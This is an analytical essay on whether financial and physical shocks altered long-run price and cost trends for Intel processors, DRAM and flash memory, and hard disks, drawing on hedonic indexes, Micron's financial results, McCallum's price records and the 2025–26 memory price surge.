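The traditional way to measure chip prices is to follow individual models from one price list to the next and average the changes. If Intel cuts the old chip from $300 to $200 when the new one appears, this *matched-model* index correctly falls by a third. If Intel keeps the old chip at $300 and buyers gradually switch to the new one, the index doesn't change, even though buyers are just as much better off.

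A *hedonic* index avoids some of this trouble. The statistician estimates how a processor's price depends on characteristics such as clock speed (the number of steps a chip takes per second), number of cores and built-in memory. The index then measures the price change between two dates for a chip with fixed characteristics. Flamm did this for 162 pairs of successive Intel price lists between 1996 and 2014. The first table shows results from the version that omits power consumption, which Intel rarely gave before late 1999.

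Such an index can easily fall faster than the cost of a transistor. Until about 2004, smaller transistors were also faster, so buyers got more speed as well as cheaper transistors. On standard benchmark programs that mostly manipulate whole numbers, the performance of Intel's desktop processors rose 58% a year from 1995 to 2000. At a constant chip price, that makes performance 37% cheaper every year. A slower fall in the index may therefore mean that chips have stopped getting faster, while transistors are still getting cheaper at the same rate.

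### Why processor prices slowed after 2001

Flamm's index fell 66% a year from September 1998 to December 2001, and 50% a year from then until April 2004. This appears to be a slowdown that began during a bust, and it has to be reconciled with premise 2.

The slowdown looks much smaller in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' official index. The index fell about 50% a year in the late 1990s and still fell 49% a year from the end of 1999 to the end of 2004, a period that contains the whole bust.

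The sharp slowdown in price declines came later, from April 2004 to January 2006, when Flamm's index fell only 10% a year. 2004 was a boom year in which chip sales passed $200 billion for the first time since 2000, as InternetNews' *Chips Hit Record Sales in 2004* reported. If a lack of investment had been holding prices up, the slowdown should have been worst in 2002 and 2003, when equipment sales were lowest, and should have eased as investment recovered.

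The bust could well have helped keep chip prices up later, because companies that stopped building factories may have had too few when customers came back. According to Semiconductor Digest, the industry was using more than 95% of its capacity by the last quarter of 2003, and sellers with full factories have little reason to cut prices. But this effect on prices would be temporary and wouldn't change what a chip cost to make.

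The end of rising clock speeds fits the timing better. By around 2003–04, chips had become so dense and fast that they produced more heat than cheap cooling could remove. Intel's Pentium 4 reached its limit in 2004. Its replacement, which had two cores running at a lower clock speed, arrived in mid-2006, and from January 2006 to January 2009 the index fell 40% a year again. This is roughly consistent with the stall coming from one design reaching its limit and the recovery coming from its replacement.

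However, performance growth on the same kind of benchmark had already dropped from 58% to 33% a year by the period that began in November 2000, close to the start of the bust and well before clock speeds stalled. The drop also coincides with a new version of the benchmark, so some of it may reflect the change of test. Even if all of it is real, Intel had presumably paid for the design work and factories behind a 2001 processor during the boom. Growth also did not return to its old rate when spending recovered, and from 2005 it slowed again, to 17% a year.

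The stall of 2004–06 was probably real, even if the Intel list prices in Flamm's data exaggerate it. Flamm also has prices from internet shops, which should reflect what ordinary buyers paid, and a hedonic index of those fell only 5% a year in the same period. Large computer makers, however, often paid less than list price. Evidence from a European antitrust case shows heavy discounts before 2006, some of them secret rebates for buying only from Intel. According to a complaint by US regulators, the rebates to Dell had grown to about three-quarters of that company's operating income by 2006. If rebates were growing while list prices stood still, list prices understate how fast prices fell for the buyers who received them.

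### The dispute over measurement

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) think there was no lasting slowdown. From the same Intel price lists, they estimate that quality-adjusted prices fell 42% a year in 2000–04, 46% in 2004–09 and 42% in 2009–13 (as cited in Flamm). They measure a chip's quality by its benchmark score alone and use only prices from its first four quarters on the market.

There was good reason to discard the later prices. In the early 2000s, Intel cut a chip's list price steeply as the chip aged, but by 2011–12 it hardly cut the price at all. Favoured customers may have been getting discounts that grew as a chip aged, or few people may still have been buying old chips at list price. In either case, an index that gives full weight to the list prices of old chips will miss progress.

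Flamm agrees that Intel's behaviour changed, but attributes the disagreement to something else. Sawyer and So (2017) repeated the exercise using only early prices and found a similarly rapid fall after 2009. When they controlled for other chip characteristics as well as the benchmark score, the estimated fall was much smaller, and statistical tests firmly rejected leaving them out. Early prices may also be unrepresentative, because sales of an Intel chip usually peak after its first year.

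Other characteristics matter even if the benchmark captures performance, because a price reflects the cost of making a chip as well as its usefulness to the buyer, and two chips with the same score can differ considerably in cost. In a simulation where prices actually fell by $10, Flamm shows that an equation using speed alone gives a fall of $75.

Flamm also tested for hidden discounts by comparing list and retail prices for 163 processor models between 2000 and 2010. If Intel had begun secretly discounting older chips after 2006, their retail prices should have started to fall further below list as the chips aged, but they did not. However, the test does not cover contract prices for large computer makers, which remain secret, and the retail data stop in 2010, just when Intel was revising its list prices less often.

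A crude calculation suggests that the true rate of price decline after 2010 lies between the two estimates. Performance was growing 17% a year on one group of benchmark programs and about 24% on another. If the typical chip's price had stayed the same, the price per unit of performance would have fallen 15–19% a year. For it to fall 42% a year, chip prices would have had to drop by roughly 30% a year, at a time when Intel was telling shareholders that it was raising its average selling price. Flamm's figure of a 3% annual decline would require the typical chip's price to rise more than 10% a year. The calculation makes both estimates look doubtful, but it cannot refute either, because hedonic indexes do not treat performance this simply.

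The dispute hardly matters for the dot-com bust. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimate that prices fell 42% a year in 2000–04. Flamm estimates 50% a year for most of the same period, and the official index shows 49%.

### Did the financial crisis cause the later slowdown?

The dispute matters much more for 2008–09. On Flamm's index, processor prices fell 40% a year before January 2009, 14% a year from then until November 2010, and 3% a year from then until July 2014. In Intel's 2012 figures, the yearly fall in the cost of a transistor slowed from 28% to 18% in the interval that contains the crisis. These slowdowns lasted, unlike the stall of 2004–06.

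But part of the slowdown in cost reduction came before the collapse in spending. Each new generation cut costs by less than the last, with reductions of 51% at 65 nm, 44% at 45 nm and 36% at 32 nm. If every generation had taken exactly two years, costs would have fallen by 30% a year, then 25%, then 20%, so half of the slowdown had happened by the end of 2007.

Equipment sales more than doubled in 2010, but transistor costs did not return to their earlier rate of decline. The next generation, 22 nm, cut the cost of a transistor by almost the same percentage as the one before. Performance growth is also evidence against the crisis as the cause of the slowdown. On programs that use whole-number arithmetic, performance grew 17% a year from 2005 to 2012 and 17% a year from 2013 to 2016, so growth had already slowed before the crisis began.

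Flamm describes several technical causes. Transistors took up more area than ideal halving would imply because the wiring between them had become so complex. The cost of processing a given area of silicon, which had once been nearly constant, was rising 7–8% a year at Intel. A set of the masks that print a design onto silicon cost at most $700,000 in 2001 and at least $10 million at 14 nm. Intel could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of processors, but smaller chip designers could not. Several of them complained that transistors had become more expensive at 20 nm, and the graphics-chip companies Nvidia and AMD skipped that generation.

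The worst delay came even later, when Intel's 10 nm generation arrived at the end of 2019, more than five years after 14 nm. Chip makers had recovered from the financial crisis long before then, so a lack of money in 2009 is a poor explanation for the delay.

Intel's pricing probably explains some of why processor prices nearly stopped falling after 2010. The company had settled its antitrust case with AMD in 2009, faced much weaker competition and set out to raise its profit margins. But higher margins can explain only part of the change. If the cost of making a chip of fixed quality had kept falling 20% a year from November 2010 to July 2014 while its price fell 3% a year, the ratio of price to cost would have doubled, and a gross margin of 60% would have risen to 80%. Slower progress in costs, or a fault in the price index, must explain much of the rest.

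The crisis may still have done damage by preventing a move to larger wafers. In 2005 Intel expected 450 mm wafers to arrive with the 22 nm generation and to lower processing costs as the previous increase in wafer size had done, but they were never introduced. Preparing for them would have been a large expense in the years when budgets were tightest, so the crisis may have helped end the project. If the new wafers would have saved as much as the previous increase in size, their absence made a difference of about a third to the cost of making each transistor. That is a serious loss, but it happened once and could not by itself have reduced the gains from every later generation.

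### The verdict for logic chips

Premise 1 holds. In both episodes, equipment sales fell by almost three times as much as the definition of a bust requires, and even the protected budgets of logic-chip makers fell by more than a fifth in 2009.

Premise 2 holds for the dot-com bust, with a qualification about timing. Transistor costs fell about 30% a year both before and after the bust, and two further generations arrived on schedule by the end of 2007, so a lasting change of slope is very unlikely. It is harder to rule out a level shift. The late arrival of 90 nm makes a shift of nine months to a year more likely than not, though engineering problems may have caused it. The stall in processor prices in 2004–06 was mostly due to a technical setback, perhaps combined with a temporary price swing.

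The timetable is best described as unchanged through the financial crisis. Costs did begin to fall more slowly at around that time, but the slowdown started before the crisis and continued after spending recovered, which suggests a technical cause. This conclusion is less secure than the one about 2001–02, because the effects of an overlapping bust and technical slowdown are hard to separate using two contradictory cost indexes from a single company. Intel is also a favorable example, because it was the richest firm in the business and the best placed to keep upgrading when others could not.

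## Memory-chip downturns and the difference between price and cost

Intel could afford to keep upgrading through both spending collapses, which made it a fairly easy test of premise 2. Memory makers are a harder test, because most of the companies that made memory chips thirty years ago have since left the business. But the record for memory consists mostly of prices, which can stay far from cost for years.

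Besides DRAM, the other main kind of memory chip is flash memory, or NAND, which keeps its data when the power goes off. Phones, memory cards and solid-state drives use it.

### How the memory cycle works

A cycle usually starts with a shortage. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that in 1993, computers running Windows needed about four times as much memory as earlier ones. Prices rose, and the leading DRAM makers earned gross margins well above 50%, so less than half of their revenue went on production costs. Chip makers responded by announcing about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996 alone.

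A new factory takes years to build, equip and bring up to full output. A factory started in response to a shortage therefore arrives too late to relieve it, and at about the same time as the factories competitors started for the same reason. In this case the market became oversupplied while companies were still announcing new factories, and prices fell more than 60%.

A glut would end quickly if makers produced less, but whether they do depends on the difference between cash cost and full cost. *Cash cost* is what a maker saves by not producing a chip, mainly materials, electricity and labour. *Full cost* adds a share of the money already spent on the factory and its equipment. Premise 2 is about full cost, because a maker that never recovers its investment will eventually stop investing.

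Suppose a gigabyte has a full cost of $2.00, of which $0.90 is cash cost and $1.10 is for the factory and equipment. If the market price drops to $1.30, the maker loses $0.70 on every gigabyte it sells. If it shuts down, it loses $1.10 for every gigabyte it would have made, because it has already paid for the factory and equipment. It therefore keeps producing, and so do its rivals, which keeps the price low. Shutting down loses less money only when the price drops below $0.90.

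Output can even grow during a glut. A factory that moves to a newer process gets more bits from each wafer, and makers seldom abandon such a move halfway when demand weakens.

Memory makers do eventually cut back, ordering less equipment and leaving some of what they have idle. Patel and colleagues estimate that they use about 95% of their capacity in a strong boom and as little as 50% in a deep downturn. The weakest companies run out of cash, cannot pay for the next manufacturing process, fall further behind on cost and leave the industry. The number of significant DRAM makers has fallen from about 20 in the mid-1990s to three or four today.

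Investment cuts during a downturn lead to the next shortage. Memory makers cut investment sharply during the financial crisis, so they had too little capacity when smartphones and cloud computing took off in 2009 and 2010, and prices rose again.

### The crash of 2007–08

DRAM prices closely followed the financial news, according to Hutcheson's account in Chip History. In 2006 they fell only 2.9% a quarter. In August 2007 banks stopped lending to one another, and for the rest of that year prices fell at a rate of 32% a quarter. They steadied in early 2008. On 15 September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Spot prices (for immediate delivery) dropped 21% in a week, and DRAM prices fell at a rate of 40% a quarter until December.

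The price per bit fell by half or more in two successive years. This had happened only once before, in the slump of 1997–98.

Technological progress cannot explain falls like these. A price that falls 40% a quarter falls 87% in a year. To match that by cutting costs, a maker would have to produce almost eight times as many bits for the same money within twelve months. Patel and colleagues estimate that even in DRAM's best years, bits per unit area grew about a hundredfold per decade, or 1.6-fold a year. Chips also lost a fifth of their value in the week after Lehman's bankruptcy, though makers must have produced most of them before it.

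Hutcheson compares the episode to a run on the stock market. Computer makers expected weak sales, so they ordered less memory and sold off their inventory. Memory makers sold as much as they could because their chips would be worth less the following month. Each side's selling lowered the price further and gave the other side more reason to sell.

### What happened to cost during the crash

Micron's results give some idea of how costs moved in the same period. The company's financial year ends around the start of September. The last column of the table estimates the cost of making DRAM from its price and the gross margin on all of Micron's memory products, which assumes that DRAM and flash were equally unprofitable. All figures except the margins are changes from the year before.

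| Financial year | DRAM price per gigabit | DRAM gigabits sold | Gross margin on memory | Implied DRAM cost per gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | −23% | | 17% | |
| 2008 | −51% | about +70% | −5% | −38% |
| 2009 | −52% | +56% | −12% | −49% |

Over the last two years, the price fell 76% and the implied cost fell 68%. The cost estimates are rough. Micron wrote down the value of unsold chips late in its 2008 financial year, which moved some costs from one year to the other. Correcting for this gives cost declines of about 40% in the first year and 45% in the second. Either way, costs fell at least as fast as DRAM's long-run rate of around 36% a year.

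Micron's sales to Intel give a more direct measure of cost for flash. Micron produced flash in a joint venture with Intel, and sold Intel its share at prices close to cost. In the 2009 financial year, the worst year of the bust, the cost per gigabit of that flash fell 61%, more than the 52% fall in the average price that Micron's other flash customers paid.

This is more impressive than it looks, because idle equipment raises the full cost of each unit. In the earlier example, a factory that dropped from 95% to 50% of capacity would spread its equipment cost over about half as many gigabytes, raising it from $1.10 to $2.09 per gigabyte. Micron slowed production at several factories in 2009 and still reduced its costs.

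Much of the improvement probably came from investments Micron made before the bust. In 2007 and 2008 it increased flash production at two factories that used larger 300 mm wafers and converted a third factory to make DRAM on wafers of that size. During the crash it shut down older production lines that used smaller wafers. By the spring of 2009, Micron was also moving to newer processes, and its gross margin on memory rose from −30% to 11% in one quarter. Some of that gain came from selling chips whose value it had already written down.

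The bust delayed new capacity. In October 2008, Micron and Intel stopped equipping a flash factory in Singapore and left the building almost finished but empty. The factory's output later helped Micron double the amount of flash it sold in its 2012 financial year, according to TechPowerUp.

Micron survived, so it may be an unusually favourable case. But the failure of a weak maker does not necessarily raise the industry's average cost. Companies that go bankrupt tend to have the highest costs, and a competitor may take over their factories. As Qimonda was failing, Micron bought Qimonda's stake in the Taiwanese DRAM maker Inotera for $398 million and planned to convert Inotera's production to Micron's technology.

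### The downturns of 2018–19 and 2022–23

The next two downturns were easier for the survivors, although prices again fell steeply. The contract price of a 4-gigabyte module, which large buyers agree with the makers, dropped from $34.50 to $31 in the last quarter of 2018, TechPowerUp reported. The price tracker DRAMeXchange had expected a 25% fall in the first quarter of 2019, then found prices falling faster than at any time since 2011, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory Pricing Is Falling Faster Than It Has Since 2011*. Most makers were holding about six weeks' worth of unsold chips.

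Spending on memory factories fell far enough in 2019 to count as a bust, but the industry-wide total hardly shows it. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment fell only 7% that year, according to SEMI (2020). Sales to South Korea, home to the two largest memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, fell 44%, while sales to Taiwan, where most chip production is logic, rose 68%.

In the 2022–23 downturn, the price of DRAM fell from about $2.60 a gigabyte in mid-2022 to $1.30 early the next year, according to the blogger ksec in *DRAM prices hit historic low*. Ksec thought many of these prices were below cost and so saw no reason to change long-term forecasts. In November 2022, IC Insights predicted in *2023 Semi Capex Forecast Sees Largest Decline Since 2008-09* that memory makers would cut capital spending by at least 25% the following year. Such forecasts have often been badly wrong, but the collapse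 in Lam Research's orders is consistent with this one.

### Did prices return to the old line?

John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, compiled the longest price record for memory, collecting DRAM prices going back to 1957. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which continues the dataset, states that it shows the cheapest listed retail price, not the average price or what large buyers pay. During a glut, the cheapest listing may well be a clearance sale, so the series probably exaggerates crashes.

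Flash has no comparable record. McCallum's flash series covers only 2003–2017 and mostly follows the cheapest USB sticks, according to Our World in Data's *Historical price of flash memory* (2024). Stanford's series begins in 2010, follows solid-state drives and relies on four approximate values before 2016.

Bergal (2020) fitted a trend to McCallum's DRAM prices and found an average decline of 36% a year. At that rate, prices would have dropped 59% in the two years after the crash of 2007–08 began. Micron's DRAM price dropped 76%, which left it 43% below where that rate would have put it.

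After a crash, prices usually fall slowly for a few years until the trend line comes down to meet them, rather than jumping back up to it. In Hutcheson's figures, DRAM prices fell about 4% a quarter, or 15% a year, in 2001–05, then dropped quickly in the crash of 2007–08. The long-run rate of 36% is therefore an average of quiet years and crashes. After 2008, two years of decline at the quiet-year rate would have brought Micron's price back to the trend line.

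This makes a change of slope hard to recognise, because any quiet spell looks like one. Bergal found that McCallum's prices fell only 15% a year from 2010 onwards, the same rate as in 2001–05. But this time the slow decline lasted most of a decade, despite a crash. Patel and colleagues describe a DRAM product whose contract price fell 46% between the first half of 2010 and that November, and Micron's average DRAM price fell 45% in its 2012 financial year.

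Bergal's version of McCallum's data ends in 2018, when prices were near a peak, which makes the slowdown look somewhat worse than it was. But a second dataset Bergal examined includes the 2019 price fall and shows an even slower decline of 12% a year since 2010, compared with 33% a year over its whole length. The two datasets may share some sources. Blok's *Trends in Computing (2011)*, a page with figures up to 2021, also notes a dramatic slowdown in the price trends of computer components.

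Because DRAM prices fell by 15% a year from 2010 instead of 36%, the price of a gigabyte in 2018 was almost ten times what it would have been at the old rate. DRAM prices are so erratic that even this gap is only about two standard deviations under Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model. But there is also physical evidence of a slowdown, since Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density has only doubled over the past decade. If the cost of processing a wafer had stayed the same, a hundredfold increase in density per decade would lower the cost per bit by 37% a year, and a doubling would lower it by only 7%.

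The financial crisis might have contributed by driving out competitors and letting the survivors charge more. Yet even an increase in gross margin from 20% to 60% would only double the ratio of price to cost, far short of a tenfold gap. A shortage of money is not a convincing explanation either, because density growth did not return to its old pace even when memory makers earned record amounts of cash in 2017–18. Patel and colleagues blame the physics of the DRAM cell, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The part that holds the charge is now up to 100 times as tall as it is wide and contains so few electrons that the charge is hard to read.

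Memory therefore resembles logic in that its slope flattened around the time of the financial crisis, but for reasons that have little to do with the crisis.

### The price rise of 2025–26

The sharpest break from the trend in memory prices came during a boom. AI data centres need large amounts of DRAM, some of it as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed next to an AI processor. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) explains that producing HBM takes capacity away from ordinary DRAM. By the first quarter of 2026, prices had passed the highest level in the analysts' most extreme scenario.

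Spot prices moved first. The price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current DRAM standard, rose from $6.84 to $27.20 in the last quarter of 2025, according to soychristian's *Will RAM Ever Be Cheap Again?*. It was about $37 in the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year*. By 27 November it had reached $60.33, almost nine times the price little more than a year earlier, according to Kwon (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*.

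Contract prices matter more to large buyers. The table gives quarterly changes as estimated or forecast by the research firm TrendForce.

| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 Q2 | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| 2026 Q3 | +13–18% | +13–18% |
| 2026 Q4 | +10–15% | +8–13% |
| 2027 Q1 | +5–10% | 0 to −5% |
| 2027 Q2 | +3–8% | falling |
| 2027 Q3 | 0 to +5% | |
| 2027 Q4 | 0 to +5% | |

The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Tom's Hardware. The third-quarter figures and the fourth-quarter DRAM figures come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The 2027 DRAM forecasts come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), and the remaining flash forecasts come from Kwon. If these estimates are right, the contract price of ordinary DRAM roughly doubled in the last three quarters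 of 2026 and will rise by another 8–31% in 2027.

These averages hide large differences between buyers. Long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Buyers without such contracts presumably pay more.

In its latest outlook, from 27 November, TrendForce expects DRAM prices to be flat in the second half of 2027, with the first broad fall in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). Buyers are already more cautious. Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) mentions uncertainty about US policy on data centres and a possible change in how Nvidia helps finance neoclouds, young companies that rent out AI chips and usually buy them with debt.

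Samsung expects the memory shortage to continue through 2028, and SK Hynix says it has effectively sold its output through 2029, counting contracts still under negotiation. Both companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, but signed contracts are better evidence than a forecast. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Yicai reports that total bits shipped are still growing, so the reduction may mainly affect customers without long-term contracts.

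Flash is further along in the cycle. Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders for 2027, while flash makers plan to raise capital spending by 26.7%, to $29.9 billion, and output by 25–30%, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (Kwon, 2026). If flash prices fall as expected, they will fall while the makers are still increasing their spending.

### How many years of progress the boom undid

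In August 2026, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire calculated that memory prices had returned to their 2007 level, TechSpot (2026) reported. A rough check supports this. According to Chip History, a Gartner analyst predicted in January 2007 that the price of 512 megabits of DRAM would fall 27.9% that year to $4.27, which implies an average of about $5.92 in 2006. The price then at least halved in each of the next two years, to no more than $1.48. In late November 2026, the spot price of 512 megabits of DDR5 was $1.89, which is higher than the price after the 2007–08 crash.

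Inflation makes the reversal look larger than it is, since a dollar bought more in 2007. Retail prices have still risen sharply. The average 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $675 in the US in late November (Pritchard, 2026, *RAM Prices in 2027*), though some kits cost considerably less. DDR4, the previous standard, cost 8.6 times as much in September as it had ten years earlier (Sozinov, 2026, *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*).

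The DDR5 chip's price increase cancelled thirteen years of price declines, partly because memory had been getting cheaper by only 15% a year. At the old rate of decline, 36% a year, the same increase would have cancelled five years.

### Why a boom can break a price trend more visibly

The crash of 2007–08 left Micron's DRAM price 43% below the long-run line. Given the yearly noise that Farmer and Lafond estimate for DRAM, that gap is one standard deviation, which is indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuation. In the recent boom, memory prices have risen more than 400% since the start of 2024, according to a J.P. Morgan estimate cited by TechSpot. A fivefold increase by August 2026 is more than three standard deviations above a line that falls 15% a year, and more than four above the old line, which fell 36% a year.

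Memory prices have more room to rise than to fall. When the price drops below cash cost, makers start to shut down production, which slows or stops the fall. No similar limit applies in a shortage, when the price can keep rising until enough buyers stop buying. The largest buyers have so far kept buying, even though memory will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026). More supply would bring the price down, but new factories take years to build.

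For buyers of AI hardware, a boom can therefore slow the growth of computing capacity even when production costs keep falling, and a bust can temporarily let them buy much more capacity per dollar.

### Production costs during the boom

Direct figures on memory production costs in 2025–26 are scarce. But the price of the DDR5 chip quadrupled within one quarter, and factories already running cannot have become four times as expensive to operate in three months.

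Current prices also have little to do with how difficult the chips are to make. In late November an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip sold for $42.71 on the spot market, according to Kwon. That is $5.34 per gigabit, compared with $3.77 for the newer DDR5. TrendForce expects HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, EconoTimes reports. DDR4 thus sells for nearly as much per gigabit as the highest price expected for HBM4, which requires makers to stack chips on top of one another.

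The cost of making ordinary DRAM probably continued to fall. Samsung's newest DRAM process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than its process of two generations earlier, according to Patel and colleagues. If a wafer costs the same to process, each bit costs 41% less to make. If the new wafer costs 20% more, each bit still costs 29% less. These savings apply only to factories that have switched to the new process, and new processes produce more defective chips at first. The price of a gigabyte of HBM, however, rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, partly because taller stacks are harder to produce.

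If costs have kept falling, DRAM prices could drop a long way without further progress in manufacturing. Suppose the DDR5 chip keeps its current price until the start of 2028 and then halves in price in each of the next two years, which would match the crashes of 1997–98 and 2007–08. After those two years, it would still cost more than twice as much as in the autumn of 2025. If it instead fell as fast as prices did after Lehman's bankruptcy, it would return to its 2025 price in a little over a year.

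## Hard disks through the 2008 crisis and the 2011 floods

The hard disk industry went through two shocks within three years, so it can be used to test the effects of both a lack of money and a lack of working factories. In 2008–09 credit was scarce and customers were cutting back, but the factories were intact. In October 2011 floods in Thailand shut down disk factories, and the resulting shortage brought disk makers strong profits.

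### Areal density

A hard disk stores bits as tiny magnetised patches on spinning platters. *Areal density* is the number of bits stored per unit of platter area. Doubling it nearly halves the cost per gigabyte, because a drive needs much the same motor, platters and heads however many bits fit on it. About $100 bought a 500-gigabyte drive in December 2007, twice that capacity a year later, and four times that capacity by October 2010.

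*The impact of areal density and millions of square inches* (Fontana, Decad and Hetzler, 2013) reports that higher storage density tends to reduce the cost per bit, while extra manufacturing capacity leaves it unchanged or raises it slightly. If that is right, a bust that only stops disk makers from building factories should do little harm to the cost trend, but one that cuts the research behind higher density could do a lot.

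### Prices from 1998 to 2015

John McCallum, whose memory prices appeared earlier, also recorded prices for the cheapest disks he could find. The blog post *First 1GB HARD DISK DRIVE* (2020) reproduces his table. The prices below are those he recorded closest to mid-October each year, so the 2011 figure is from just before the floods affected prices.

| October | Price per gigabyte | Change from the year before |
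|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $24.80 | |
| 1999 | $10.20 | −59% |
| 2000 | $4.07 | −60% |
| 2001 | $2.59 | −36% |
| 2002 | $1.22 | −53% |
| 2003 | $1.06 | −13% |
| 2004 | $0.609 | −43% |
| 2005 | $0.623 | +2% |
| 2006 | $0.264 | −58% |
| 2007 | $0.210 | −20% |
| 2008 | $0.133 | −37% |
| 2009 | $0.080 | −40% |
| 2010 | $0.050 | −38% |
| 2011 | $0.040 | −20% |
| 2012 | $0.050 | +25% |
| 2013 | $0.043 | −14% |
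| 2014 | $0.036 | −16% |
| 2015 | $0.030 | −17% |

Single years are unreliable, because each price is one listing in one shop. The odd figure for 2005, for example, comes from a November listing that was dearer per gigabyte than one from June. Averages over longer periods are safer:

| Period (October to October) | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| 1998–2000, before the dot-com bust | 60% |
| 2000–02, dot-com bust | 45% |
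| 2002–07, between the busts | 30% |
| 2007–09, financial crisis | 38% |
| 2009–11, after the crisis | 29% |
| 2011–15, floods and aftermath | 7% |

Other records agree reasonably well for the later years. *Cost Comparisons*, a list of prices kept from 2007 to 2022, shows disks at $0.20 per gigabyte in April 2008 and $0.10 in December 2009. Backblaze, a storage company that buys disks in bulk, paid more than $0.11 per gigabyte in 2009 and just under $0.03 in 2017, according to its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*. The price it paid fell about 15% a year over that period, which includes the end of the fast decline and several slow years.

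### The two financial shocks

Disk prices after the dot-com bust fit premise 2 poorly. Prices fell 52% a year between October 1991 and October 2000, but only 30% a year in the five years after the bust. If they had kept falling at the earlier rate, a gigabyte would have cost about 2.5 cents in October 2007 instead of 21 cents. Under Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, with their estimate of the noise in disk prices, the gap is a little under two standard deviations. Of the four outcomes, this is a lasting change of slope, at least in price.

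It is unclear whether the bust caused the slowdown in price declines. Prices fell faster during the bust than after it, but a cut in research could take a few years to affect the drives on sale. The industry was also consolidating. Quantum's disk business merged with Maxtor in 2001, and Hitachi took over IBM's disk operations in 2002, according to eWeek.

A simpler explanation, based on the longer record, is that the 1990s were exceptional. In McCallum's table, the price of disk storage fell 30% a year from January 1985 to October 1991, and an average of 29% a year from 1956 to October 2011. After the dot-com bust, prices went back to falling at about that rate. This explanation seems better, but it relies on sparse early data, and prices would have followed much the same pattern if the bust had ended a boom in research.

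The financial crisis is easier to classify as the "no change" outcome, with perhaps a slight improvement. Prices per gigabyte fell 30% a year before it, 38% a year during it and 29% a year afterwards. In October 2009 a gigabyte cost over a fifth less than its 2002–07 trend, and two years later it was still that far below. This suggests that makers weren't merely dumping stock during the crisis, because prices should then have returned to the trend once demand recovered.

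It is less clear how much disk makers cut their own capital spending in either downturn, so this case partly tests how the technology fares when customers are short of money. Micron's DRAM price fell 76% in the two worst years of its crash, whereas disk prices fell 62% from October 2007 to October 2009, not far from the 51% expected over two ordinary years.

### The floods of 2011

Between 15 and 21 October 2011, floodwater entered three industrial parks that contained all the Thai plants of Western Digital and Toshiba, two of the five remaining disk makers. *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*, a blog post, reports that all of those plants stopped and puts Thailand's share of world disk production at a quarter. Seagate's plants did not flood, but the company ran short of components. DW reported that the floods were the country's worst in 50 years and killed more than 660 people.

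How much prices rose depended on the buyer. Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012) cites figures from the research firm IHS showing that the average price of a drive across the whole market rose 28%, from $51 in the third quarter to $66 in the fourth, while shipments fell 29%. McCallum's cheapest listing nearly doubled, from $0.040 per gigabyte on 17 October to $0.079 on 12 January. One-terabyte drives at the online shop Newegg rose 180% in a month. Large computer makers presumably had contracts that protected them from the largest increases.

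According to IHS figures, customers spent only about 8% less in the fourth quarter than in the third but received 29% fewer drives. A factory closure can therefore be quite profitable for the affected industry, and Tom's Hardware's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices* mentions strong profits for disk makers. A financial shock, by contrast, usually lowers prices and leaves sellers with less money to invest.

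Production recovered much sooner than prices. IHS expected output to return to normal by the third quarter of 2012 but prices to stay above their old level until 2014. McCallum's series returned to $0.040 in November 2013, 25 months after the floods. *Cost Comparisons* reports that the price was back to its April 2011 level by April 2014.

The price of a gigabyte returned to its pre-flood level but not to its earlier trend. If it had kept falling 30% a year, it would have reached 1.9 cents by November 2013, less than half the actual price. The price did not resume its old rate of decline after that either. McCallum's price was 1.94 cents in September 2020, an average fall of about 8% a year since October 2011. In Canada, Blok's chart showed storage per dollar rising exponentially until the floods, but by 2021 Blok found that a dollar was buying slightly less storage over time.

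Hard disk prices clearly fell more slowly than they used to when the decline is measured from October 2011, before the shortage. From the peak in January 2012 to January 2015, prices fell 25% a year, which looks like a return to normal, but much of that drop came from the shortage ending.

The floods seem to have caused only a temporary price swing. They closed factories without destroying the knowledge of how to make dense disks, and the factories were producing again within a year. The floods cannot easily explain why prices were still falling slowly in 2020, so the lasting slowdown in price declines needs another cause.

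### Why the old slope did not return

One possible explanation is that density was reaching a technical limit. Smaller magnetised patches lose their magnetism more easily, and materials that hold it better are harder to write on. One way around this is heat-assisted recording, which briefly warms each spot during writing. The technology has been slow to arrive. According to Compton (2026), in *Western Digital Earnings*, two of Western Digital's largest cloud customers will not finish testing such drives until early 2027, a quarter later than the company first promised.

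McCallum's listings fit this explanation. The drive with the lowest price per gigabyte held 500 gigabytes in September 2007 and 2 terabytes in July 2010, so its capacity quadrupled in under three years. An 8-terabyte drive first had the lowest price per gigabyte nearly six years later, in April 2016, and drives of that size did not regularly have it until 2019. The capacity of the cheapest drive is a crude measure of density because makers can also add platters, and Stanford warns against inferring a capacity trend from the cheapest listings.

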